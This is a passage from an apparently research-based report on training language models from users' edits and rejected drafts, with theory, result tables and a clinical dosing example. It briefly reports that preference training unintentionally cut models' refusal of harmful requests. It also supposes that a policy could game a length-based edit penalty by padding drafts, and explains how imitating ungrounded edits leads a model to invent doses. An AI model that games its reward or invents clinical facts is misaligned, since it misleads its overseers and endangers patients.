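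The balance equation also implies that editing moves a policy towards the best one. If every draft came from the best policy, edits would turn the faulty line into the correct one as often as the reverse, so the mix of texts would stay the same. Misra and colleagues further assume that the user turns any draft into the single best output with a probability of at least γ (gamma). The distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. Each round of editing multiplies the distance to the best policy by at most 1 − γ, so if γ is 0.3, at most 70% of it remains. If the developer then trains a policy to write like the edited texts and users edit its drafts, at most 49% remains, apart from training errors. Misra and colleagues prove that repeating this with ever larger batches brings the average shortfall towards zero.

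γ could well be high for a single dose line, but it is hard to take literally for a whole summary, because two doctors will almost never write the same two pages word for word. γ would then be close to zero, and so would the guaranteed progress.

### When each method needs the least data

For all three methods, halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples the number of records that suffices, but the methods differ in their other requirements.

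SFT trains a policy to write the users' edited versions of the old model's drafts. If users fix only part of each draft, the policy learns to write partly fixed drafts, and more records won't help. The theory bounds this shortfall by a constant times (1 − γ) times the old model's distance from the best policy. If that distance is 0.5, the bound before multiplying by the constant is 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and 0.45 when γ is 0.1.

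DPO has no such leftover, because it requires only a label for which version is better. But its pairs need to cover the kinds of text a newly trained policy might write. If the policy drifts towards texts unlike any draft or edit in the records, nothing in the data will correct it.

Reinforcement learning on the predicted cost doesn't need the balance equation. It does require that the old model already produces good drafts often enough for the records to include their costs, and that the cost is easy to predict, for instance from a few features.

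A developer whose users thoroughly rewrite drafts should therefore start with SFT, and one whose users fix a little at a time should lean towards DPO. These results show how many records are enough, though, and a method may need far fewer in practice.

### An experiment with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. Both tasks came from earlier work by Gao and others, who used a model to describe users' preferences in words. The articles in each task came from four kinds of source, each with a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts without being given the list or the kind of source, so it had to infer the preferences from the article.

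The "user" was a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, which saw the list and edited each draft to match. Misra and colleagues ran a strong user, which applied the whole list every time, and a weak user, which applied a random part of it, like a person who makes only a few changes at a time. Each edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. After training, every model wrote 200 new drafts for the strong user, and the researchers repeated each test with three random seeds.

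They also tried two combinations. The early ensemble adds the SFT objective to the DPO objective and trains one model on the sum. The late ensemble keeps the separately trained models and chooses among them during the test. The table gives the average edit cost, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
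|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Early ensemble | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Late ensemble | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

SFT behaved much as the theory predicts. On summaries, it cut the cost by over 40% when it learned from the strong user, but hardly at all with the weak one. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user on both tasks, although its lead of 0.10 on summaries is smaller than SFT's variation between seeds (±0.19).

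The theory does not predict the result for DPO on the strong user's summaries. The user changed 1.079 words per word of draft after DPO training, compared with 0.946 without any training. The ratio can exceed 1 because the user can, for example, replace the whole draft and then add more. DPO also did worse with the strong user's edits than with the weak user's, though the strong user's edits carried more information about the hidden preferences.

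Misra and colleagues don't explain the failure, but they report that DPO and the early ensemble both tended to learn to repeat text until they reached the length limit. They therefore cut off any output, from any method, once it started repeating 200 characters in a row. Without this repair, the figures for DPO would probably have been even worse. The pairs cannot have been useless, because the early ensemble reached 0.209 with the same records. It also had the SFT term, which keeps the edited version likely while DPO widens the gap. The researchers chose each model's settings by the probability it assigned to a held-out set of edited versions, rather than by how little editing its own drafts needed.

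Even the early ensemble sometimes confused one kind of source with another. In one case the hidden list included foreshadowing and emojis, but the model produced a sober set of questions and answers, the right style for a different source.

It did worst on emails with the weak user, where it barely improved on the untrained model. No method was best in every setting, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to deploy.

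### Choosing among trained models during use

The late ensemble leaves this choice to a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here the machines were the models trained with SFT, DPO and the early ensemble. The algorithm tries each model once. From then on, it picks the model with the lowest value of

C/N − α √(log t / N)

where N is how often it has used that model, C is the total edit cost of that model's drafts so far, t is the current round, and α (alpha) controls how much it experiments. The first part is the model's average cost. The second is a discount for models that the algorithm has rarely tried, whose averages are less reliable.

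For example, in round 30 one model has an average cost of 0.30 over 20 drafts, and another has 0.35 over 10. With α at 0.5, their scores are 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 and 0.35 − 0.29 = 0.06. The algorithm picks the second model for its lower score, despite its worse average, because ten drafts are too few to rule it out. The second model's discount shrinks as it is used, so if its drafts keep needing more edits than the first's, the algorithm returns to the first.

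The late ensemble needs no retraining and works with a few hundred edits, so it could adapt to users who differ from the ones in the records. But users have to do extra editing in each round that uses a worse model. On emails with the strong user's data, the late ensemble averaged 0.420, slightly worse than all three of the models it chose from, though results varied by 0.11 across seeds.

Misra and colleagues compared overall reliability using each method's worst gap to the best method across the four settings. The late ensemble (0.159) and the early one (0.161) were effectively tied, while the worst gap was 0.577 for SFT and 0.870 for DPO alone. When they tested the same models with a different simulated user, Llama 3.3 70B, the two ensembles again had by far the smallest worst gaps. On the strong user's summaries, DPO again did worse than no training (0.965 against 0.850), so its failure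 was not specific to the original simulated user.

### What real users might change

All of these users were language models. They edited every draft, never got tired, and applied the same hidden lists in training and testing. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how far to trust such stand-ins. They used real people's preferences to train Llama 3.1 8B, the model Misra and colleagues used, with DPO and a personalised variant of DPO. Then they brought back 530 of those people to chat with four models without knowing which was which, and had GPT-4o play each participant in a copy of the experiment.

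Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same overall order as the people did. Those who only judged the people's conversations swapped the top two, which were close. The simulation was much worse at predicting individual participants' favourites. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 32% of the time after its own conversations and 40% after reading the participant's, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings also depended on the order in which the models were listed. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed as best in 45% of cases and the last model listed as best in 7%.

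*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that AI agents' success rates with simulated users were lower than with real users on some tasks and higher on others. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where they succeeded with 60% of simulated users, they succeeded with only 39.0% of real ones.

Neither study is about editing, so the comparison is rough. A gap as large as the one between SFT and the early ensemble on summaries would probably also appear in a test with people, but the difference between 0.337 and 0.344 on emails might not. We can also learn little from these results about how well any of the methods would adapt to one particular doctor.

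### When edits don't improve the draft

The balance equation is a strong assumption, and learning from edits can work with a weaker one. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that edits improve the draft on average. It extended Shivaswamy and Joachims's coactive learning to language models before Misra and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier theory of learning from edits. As in Shivaswamy and Joachims's theory, the limit on the model's average shortfall is higher when edits close less of the gap to the best output. The new limit also depends on how often the model misjudges which of two texts is better, weighted by how much each mistake matters. It no longer requires a text's value to be a weighted sum of features.

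Their method also collects edits throughout training, instead of training once on a stored set. The model writes drafts and receives an improved version of each. After every 64 or so pairs, it takes a DPO step, and the updated model writes the next drafts. The edits therefore always address mistakes that the model still makes or made very recently.

Tucker and colleagues also simulated the edits, using an "expert" model trained beforehand. In one version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of each draft, and on summaries even five tokens were enough for the model to learn. In another, the expert supplied a version only slightly better than the draft. A model trained this way on Reddit summaries beat the original model in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. A model trained on the expert's choices between two of its own outputs won only 56%.

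As the model improved, the expert beat its drafts less often, and the researchers let the expert return its best attempt even when that was worse than the draft. By the end, the edit marked as better was actually worse in more than 35% of the pairs for summaries and more than 45% of those for a helpful assistant. The models still learned, and their win rates were almost the same as with clean data.

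Training may not tolerate 45% bad corrections if the errors are of another kind. The expert's failed edits were its best attempts, so many were probably only slightly worse than the draft. A doctor who copies the wrong patient's dose into a summary makes a rarer but much larger error. Errors in the simulation were also unlikely to share a cause, whereas a hospital's doctors may all follow the same outdated guideline. Even an edit that improves the draft can be a poor training target if it contains facts the model had no access to.

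### Small edits that fix grave errors

The edit cost is probably the weakest of the three signals. Suppose that, after some training, the model writes "Continue metoprolol 50 mg twice daily after discharge". The doctor has to change one word instead of two, so the edit cost falls from 0.25 to 0.125. But the original draft had the right total daily dose, and this one doubles it. A policy trained to reduce the edit cost would learn to prefer the more dangerous line. Character-based rewards have the same problem. The formula 1 − D/n gives the original draft 0.91 and the doubled dose 0.96.

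Dividing by the draft's length makes this worse in long documents. Two wrong words in a 400-word summary result in a penalty of 0.005, and a policy could lower the penalty further by adding harmless sentences that doctors leave in.

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from science. Changing "273 K" to "298 K" in a description of an experiment takes a few keystrokes, but it corrects the stated temperature, and the editor may have to check the laboratory records first. Adding "only under low-noise conditions" is a single insertion that greatly narrows a claim.

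Most edits are less important than these. Chakrabarty and colleagues classed 70% of 6,468 edits by professional writers, excluding simple deletions, as preserving the meaning. The true share may be lower, because they used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. Fang and colleagues show that it can rate two sentences as close even when one reverses cause and effect. Either way, a penalty that counts words will mostly measure changes of style, at least for prose like the text these writers edited.

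The problem also affects the theory, because the balance equation ties the direction of edits to their cost. Suppose that the model is equally likely to write the doubled dose and the correct one, and that doctors change nothing else in the line. The costs then differ by at most 0.125. With β at 0.1, doctors would correct the doubled dose at most e^(1.25), or 3.5, times as often as they would double a correct one, and no hospital could work with that many errors. A smaller β would make the wrong edit rare enough, but the same β has to apply to every edit. At 0.02, the ratio would be about 500 to 1 for any pair of texts with the same difference in cost, including two phrasings that differ only in taste.

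Researchers have tried to build better measures. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, proposed a data compression measure based on stretches of text that the two versions share. They tested it by timing experts as they corrected answers to accounting questions, which a language model had written without the relevant expert knowledge. Fang and colleagues instead use a language model to weigh each edit, so that a corrected fact counts for more than a change of wording. In logs of people revising AI suggestions, their measure had a correlation of 0.686 with editing time, compared with 0.587 for the Levenshtein distance and 0.582 for the compression measure.

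That is an improvement, but editing time measures effort rather than harm. A doctor who knows the right dose can correct a wrong one in two seconds and may then spend a minute rewriting a clumsy paragraph. Edit logs don't record how serious each error was, so someone with medical knowledge has to add that for the penalty to reflect danger.

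## What rejected drafts add to training

Fine-tuning a model on corrected text can also make it more likely to produce the faulty original. Berger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on only the corrected translations from their English–German and English–Russian data. This raised the probability of the uncorrected translations as well.

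They suggest that the model represents the two texts so similarly that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model gives the words shared by the two metoprolol lines a joint probability of 0.10, then picks the wrong schedule with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.3. The faulty line has a probability of 0.06 and the correct one 0.03. SFT on the doctor's version might double the 0.10 to 0.20 and bring both schedules to 0.45, which would give each line a probability of 0.09. The correct line's probability would triple, but the faulty line would also become 50% more likely.

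Berger and colleagues used the originals as negative examples by training with IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever wider one. The table shows how often each model gave the correction a higher average probability per token than the original. It also gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality, on which the human corrections scored 97.01 for German and 93.78 for Russian.

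| Training | German: correction more likely | German: quality | Russian: correction more likely | Russian: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 94.75 | 59.5% | 65.07 |
| SFT | 61.7% | 97.01 | 57.2% | 93.55 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 97.18 | 62.3% | 72.90 |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% | 97.48 | 63.0% | 94.40 |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 69.3% | 97.57 | 68.4% | 94.76 |

SFT improved the translations but hardly changed which version the model favoured. The small shifts in both languages were within the margin of error. IPO alone did badly on Russian. The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. A preference pair only ranks two texts, so both can stay improbable. The best results came from SFT followed by training on the preference pairs.

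No person judged these translations, and the researchers used a smaller version of the same measure to decide when to stop training. The best models also score higher than the human corrections on this measure. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

A developer learns far less from a rejected draft alone than from one paired with an expert's correction, because the pair includes the right text. If a doctor discards a two-page summary, the record rules out only that exact text, which the model would almost certainly never have written again. It doesn't show whether the dose or the tone was wrong, or what the doctor wanted instead. The rejection is useful only if training also makes similar bad texts less likely and better ones more likely.

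### How training lowers a probability

The most direct method is unlikelihood training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short phrases in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For every unwanted token with probability p, they added this to the loss:

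−log(1 − p)

The penalty is 0.92 when the model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. Welleck and colleagues combined this penalty with ordinary training on the correct next token. If the two terms have equal weight, training pushes up every other token when the unwanted token's probability is above one half, and only the correct token when it is below. Their method picked out repeated tokens automatically, but the same penalty works for any token that an expert marks as wrong.

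Under DPO, the rejected draft only has to become less likely relative to the edited version. But DPO requires a pair of outputs, and many product logs contain only a verdict on a single output.

For such logs, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss that needs only a label of good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. With equal weights, the losses are:

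good output: 1 − σ(β(r − z₀))

bad output: 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here r is the output's log-ratio, and z₀ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, a rejected draft starts with a loss of 0.5, which falls to 0.23 once its log-ratio reaches −12.

KTO updates the model most on examples near the reference point and less on those far above or below it. If the model keeps giving a rejected draft a high probability, KTO eventually ignores that draft, whereas DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Ignoring the draft helps if its label was a mistake, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard and important.

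One experiment with Llama-7B discarded 90% of the good outputs, leaving ten bad ones for every good one, and gave each remaining good output 13.33 times the weight. The resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO on the complete pairs. Another experiment kept only one answer per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the DPO model, though the margins of error overlap.

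Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for outputs judged individually, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other, and DPO for preference pairs with little noise. They usually give the good outputs slightly more total weight, but suggest the reverse where avoiding harm matters most, as in a hospital.

All the data in these KTO experiments came from comparisons, though. The researchers labelled the winner of each comparison good and the loser bad, even though the loser may have been a decent answer. The experiments show that KTO can learn without paired answers, but not how well it would learn from a programmer who dismisses correct code because it appeared at a bad moment.

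In reinforcement learning, a rejection becomes a negative reward. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out how a reward of −1 changes these scores. When an output is wrong, the score of each token the model wrote falls in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. The score of every alternative token rises in proportion to p times the alternative's own probability.

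Suppose that "50" has a probability of 0.6, "25" has 0.3 and all other tokens together have 0.1. Penalizing "50" lowers its score by 0.24, raises the score for "25" by 0.18 and raises the other scores by 0.06 in total. The alternatives that were already more probable therefore gain more. If "25" had started at 0.001, its score would have risen by only 0.0006. A penalty is therefore most useful when the right answer is already the second most probable token. It also has little effect on tokens that are almost certain. The score of a token with a probability of 0.99 falls by only 0.0099, which protects basic grammar.

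### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues then tested how much a model can improve through penalties alone. The model wrote eight attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. One copy of the model learned only from its correct attempts, and another only from penalties for its wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one try and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 tries. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems, and AIME is much harder.

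| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on its mistakes nearly matched PPO's single-try accuracy. It also kept its ability to solve problems given many tries, while the model trained only on correct attempts lost some of that ability. Rewarding a correct attempt raises the probability of that solution and lowers the probability of all others, including other correct ones. The AIME results are consistent with this, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

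*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) generalizes from this result, arguing that it is more efficient to specify what is wrong because errors are discrete and can be listed, whereas good answers vary with the context. That seems doubtful, since each of these mathematics problems has one right final answer and endless wrong ones, and the same is true of a patient's dose. Zhu and colleagues' own analysis explains the result better. The untrained model already solved 63% of the MATH problems on a single try, so when a wrong answer lost probability, there was usually a right answer already likely enough to gain it.

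Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined after hundreds of training steps when they used penalties alone, but not when they included correct attempts at one-tenth weight. They tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning. Their program checked 8,192 new attempts per batch, far more than any group of doctors could. An expert's stored rejections are far fewer, and they concern drafts that the current model might no longer write.

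Training must also treat the wrong answers as wrong. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model first learned to imitate varied lines of reasoning that ended in wrong answers, and then went through ordinary RL. It did worse on all six benchmarks than a model that had only the RL.

### Near misses

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a way for a model to benefit from imitating mistakes. They added two "heads", or small sets of extra weights, to the language model Mistral-7B. They used SFT to train the positive head on questions with correct answers and the negative head on questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the positive head minus its log-probability under the negative head,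 which lowers the score of options that resemble typical mistakes.

On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the original model answered 60.0% of questions correctly. Training on correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the negative head raised it to 81.2%. Most of the gain came from going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which added almost 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. The results were similar when Hamdan and Yuret used the original model in place of the positive head, so the only new training examples were wrong answers. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, since a few hundred wrong answers could not have taught it much science.

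They also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was "salt water", one of the question's own options. An irrelevant answer was "reduce the energy requirements", from a different science question. An unrelated answer was "is playing the piano", from a different test. Near misses worked best, but even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%.

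That last figure is a reason for some caution, because phrases about a piano can't teach a model which scientific claims are false, yet such phrases produced roughly a quarter of the gain over SFT. The negative head may partly cancel out the model's general bias toward common phrases. It might also learn how exam writers tend to word wrong options, which wouldn't help with a discharge summary. Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple-choice questions, because the two-headed model can't easily generate text.

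Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses on models that write out their reasoning. They first used RL to train a separate model, rewarding it most for well-formatted solutions that reached a wrong answer through reasoning that looked sound. In one example, a reward model scored such a solution at 3.34, slightly above the correct solution (3.21) and far above an ordinary wrong attempt (−3.13). In an automated analysis, ordinary wrong attempts mostly contained faulty logic, while the convincing ones mostly relied on a wrong fact, theorem or definition.

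Di and colleagues then used DPO on models already trained with RL. They paired each model's own correct solutions with different kinds of wrong ones. The table gives average scores over seven tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong attempts | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO with convincing wrong solutions | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

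Training on ordinary wrong attempts made all three models worse, while training on convincing wrong attempts made them slightly better. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over the RL models, but the gains in the results are only 0.24 to 0.55 points and are given without margins of error. The evidence that ordinary wrong attempts can do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that convincing ones help.

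In another experiment, Di and colleagues stopped requiring that the "wrong" solutions actually be wrong, so some of the rejected examples could be correct. The average on the five mathematics tests fell to 26.99, below the 33.28 of the model without extra training. Training on a log in which people often reject good drafts could do similar damage.

Teams that generate their own negatives have to search for near misses. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) selects them from a model's failed attempts, favouring attempts that reach a definite answer and are long enough to contain real reasoning. Products collect near misses in ordinary use, such as when a doctor corrects a draft in two places and then signs it. But DPO can go wrong when the wrong text closely resembles the right one.

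### When the better version also loses probability

The DPO loss can fall even when both the edited version and the draft become less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after training, the log-ratio is −4 for the edited version and −12 for the draft. The margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 12) = 0.8, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. But the edited version is now about 55 times less likely than before (e⁴), and the draft about 163,000 times less likely (e¹²). Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

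Berger and colleagues saw it with real corrections. After IPO without prior SFT, both the German corrections and the originals had become less likely.

The lost probability moves to other responses, which does no harm if they are also good phrasings. Razin and colleagues tested where it goes by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

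The cause is how a model represents words. Each word has a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on this pair moves the model in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two vectors share, such as the sense of refusal. The remainder may have little to do with the meaning of "No" and may happen to point towards "Yes".

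The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often. They had the model write two answers to each request and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. But the model already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and in those cases another model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models learned to prefer one refusal to another but became less likely to refuse at all.

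An edited draft and its original may be even more alike than two refusals. In the metoprolol pair, both versions begin with "Continue metoprolol", so those words have the same log-ratio in both and cancel out of the DPO loss. The entire gap must come from the dose and the words after it. There are also few correct alternatives that could gain the lost probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies had found that DPO tends to make models worse. Displacement might also explain why DPO alone made the summaries worse in the experiment by Misra and colleagues, since adding an SFT term solved the problem.

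Counting changed words is a poor way to find the dangerous pairs. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated AI answers, by several measures of similarity, and trained models on 512 pairs from each part of the ranking. Edit distance did not predict displacement. A measure based on the model's internal vectors did:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the vectors the model computes while reading the better answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the worse one. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. ‖H⁺‖² is the inner product of H⁺ with itself. The higher the CHES score, the more the probability of the better answers fell. However, these pairs consisted of separately written answers. For pairs that differ by only two or three words, edit distance might predict the drop better than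 it did here, or CHES might predict it less well.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Add an SFT term to the loss, which directly pushes the better version up. This prevented the fall in refusals.
- Train only on sufficiently different pairs. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and refusals rose by more than with the SFT term.
- Use SFT before preference training. With this order, Berger and colleagues' German corrections became more likely than in the original model, while the faulty translations stayed near or below their starting point.
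- Change the preference loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses, and adds a term that keeps the better answer's probability roughly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model.

Discarding 95% of the pairs may be acceptable when a model wrote them, but it is too wasteful when each one took a doctor's time. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wasted less by training with DPO on pairs where one answer was clearly better, then using SFT on the better answer from each of the 7,387 closest pairs. This beat DPO on three benchmarks scored by LLM judges.

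Pang and colleagues call a pair close when its two texts have similar ratings. A doctor who corrects a doubled dose changes one word and makes the line much better. Their rule would treat this as a clear pair and use DPO, even though the two texts are nearly identical. For edited drafts, it would probably make more sense to sort pairs by a model-based measure of how similar the two texts are, and to use SFT on the most similar pairs. None of these experiments tests that combination.

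### Finding the fault in a rejected draft

If one dose in a 400-word summary is wrong, a reward of −1 penalises all 400 words. Words with a high probability hardly change, but a correct word with a moderate probability can become much less likely. A correct drug name with a probability of 0.5 gets the largest possible downward push, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When a program checks thousands of attempts, the same drug name will also appear in many rewarded outputs, so the rewards should roughly cancel the undeserved penalties, but they may not when there are only a few hundred stored rejections.

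An edit already shows where the fault is, and Berger and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses this. In each round of training, the model translates the source text again, and software compares the result with the stored correction. Tokens that appear only in the model's translation get a negative weight, and the correction serves as a normal training target. The translator does no extra work, but the method can penalize a good synonym just because the translator chose another word.

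Annotators can instead highlight the words that are wrong. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) trains translation models on such highlighted passages. It applies the unlikelihood penalty inside them and uses either ordinary training or no training on the rest. But a highlighted passage usually contains harmless words too. Suppose a doctor highlights "50 mg once" in the metoprolol line. Using invented probabilities, the table shows how hard training pushes down each token's raw score, with either a separate penalty for every token or one penalty for the whole passage.

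| Token | Probability | Push with separate penalties | Push with one penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| "mg" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "once" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

With separate penalties, the strongest push falls on "mg", which is a correct token. The single penalty is −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the whole passage (0.60 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.56). The easiest way to reduce P is to lower the probability of the least likely token, so nearly all the push falls on "50", the error. *Learning from others' mistakes* uses the single penalty for this reason. However, the method relies on the error being the least likely token. If "50" had been nearly certain and "once" much less likely, most of the push would have fallen on "once".

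For long chains of reasoning, an expert can label each step or mark the first wrong one, so that training doesn't penalize the correct steps before it. Checking the final answer of a 20-step solution takes one judgement, which a program can often make, but labelling every step may take 20 judgements by someone who can follow the argument. *Learning What to Learn* instead has a stronger "teacher" model diagnose the error in one nearly correct attempt per failed problem. This is much cheaper than paying an expert, but it relies on the teacher's diagnosis being right.

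Having an expert locate, label and fix a fault in prose costs roughly 50 cents, based on the $4 per paragraph that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers. Clinical text would probably cost more, since the nurse practitioners in the study by Jeong and colleagues took far longer over each judgement. It is probably cheapest to ask experts to mark the fault when they reject the draft. A doctor who has just rejected a summary because of a wrong dose could highlight the dose in a few seconds, whereas a colleague looking for the fault a month later would have to read the whole summary and the patient's notes.

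## Which corrections mislead a model

Some corrections mislead a model because they are poor, such as the quick hacks programmers leave in finished code. Corrections that were right can also make a model worse, either because the expert knew something the model had no access to or because the correction is old and the model now writes better than the corrected text.

### When the expert knows more than the model

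Suppose the metoprolol edit is ungrounded because the doctor heard the schedule from the patient in the corridor. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited version then makes the model more likely to write "25 mg twice daily" when the notes don't contain that dose.

One such record does little harm, but a hospital may have thousands. In an invented example, 100 sets of notes leave out the current dose. The doctors, who each knew their own patient's dose, wrote "25 mg twice daily" in 40 summaries, "50 mg once daily" in 35 and "100 mg once daily" in 25. Nothing in the notes shows which patient takes which dose, so the model minimizes its loss by giving the three doses probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the software always picks the most likely text, all 100 summaries will say "25 mg twice daily", and 60 of them will be wrong. The model has learned to invent a plausible dose and never to write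 that the dose is unknown, because doctors who know the dose have no reason to write that.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the term "imitation gap" for this mismatch between what an expert and a learner can observe. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates it with an agent in a corridor that has a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only a few steps ahead, so it learns from imitation to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. It would do better to pick one direction and keep walking until it saw an end, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never has to search. In a discharge summary, the equivalent of searching would be a line such as "Confirm the metoprolol dose with the patient".

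The problem seems to be common. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the edited notes in their corpus of 30,000 encounters contain at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 cases and confirmed 80% of them (0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%). With only 20 checks, the true figure could plausibly be from a third to a half, or higher if the language model missed some ungrounded edits. The estimate also counts notes rather than edits, so a note with one ungrounded edit may also contain ten useful ones.

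Clinicians mostly edit content where this matters. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, coded 713 edits to 200 notes that two commercial products had drafted from conversations with patients. Of these edits, 27.3% concerned medication, often to add or correct a dose or frequency, and only 7.2% concerned tone or certainty. By contrast, most of the professional writers' edits described earlier kept the meaning. One doctor changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice daily). The two texts don't show whether the doctor had said "500 mg" aloud or looked it up in the patient's chart.

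Many reasons for editing also lie outside the conversation. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians explained their edits in interviews. Besides fixing what the software had misheard, they added details that billing rules or insurers require, such as how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried before spine surgery. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection.

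### Sorting edits before training

Jeong and colleagues propose to sort the edits and undo the ones that a model shouldn't imitate. They ask three questions about each atomic edit:

- Does it change clinical content? Clinical edits correct an error, add something missing, cut something inessential, make a statement more specific, or change how certain it sounds. Other edits change only formatting or style.
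- If it is clinical, is it grounded in the notes that the model received?
- Would clinicians in general make it, or does it reflect one person's or group's preference? The researchers call these edits global and personal.

Applied to the metoprolol line, the answers might be as follows.

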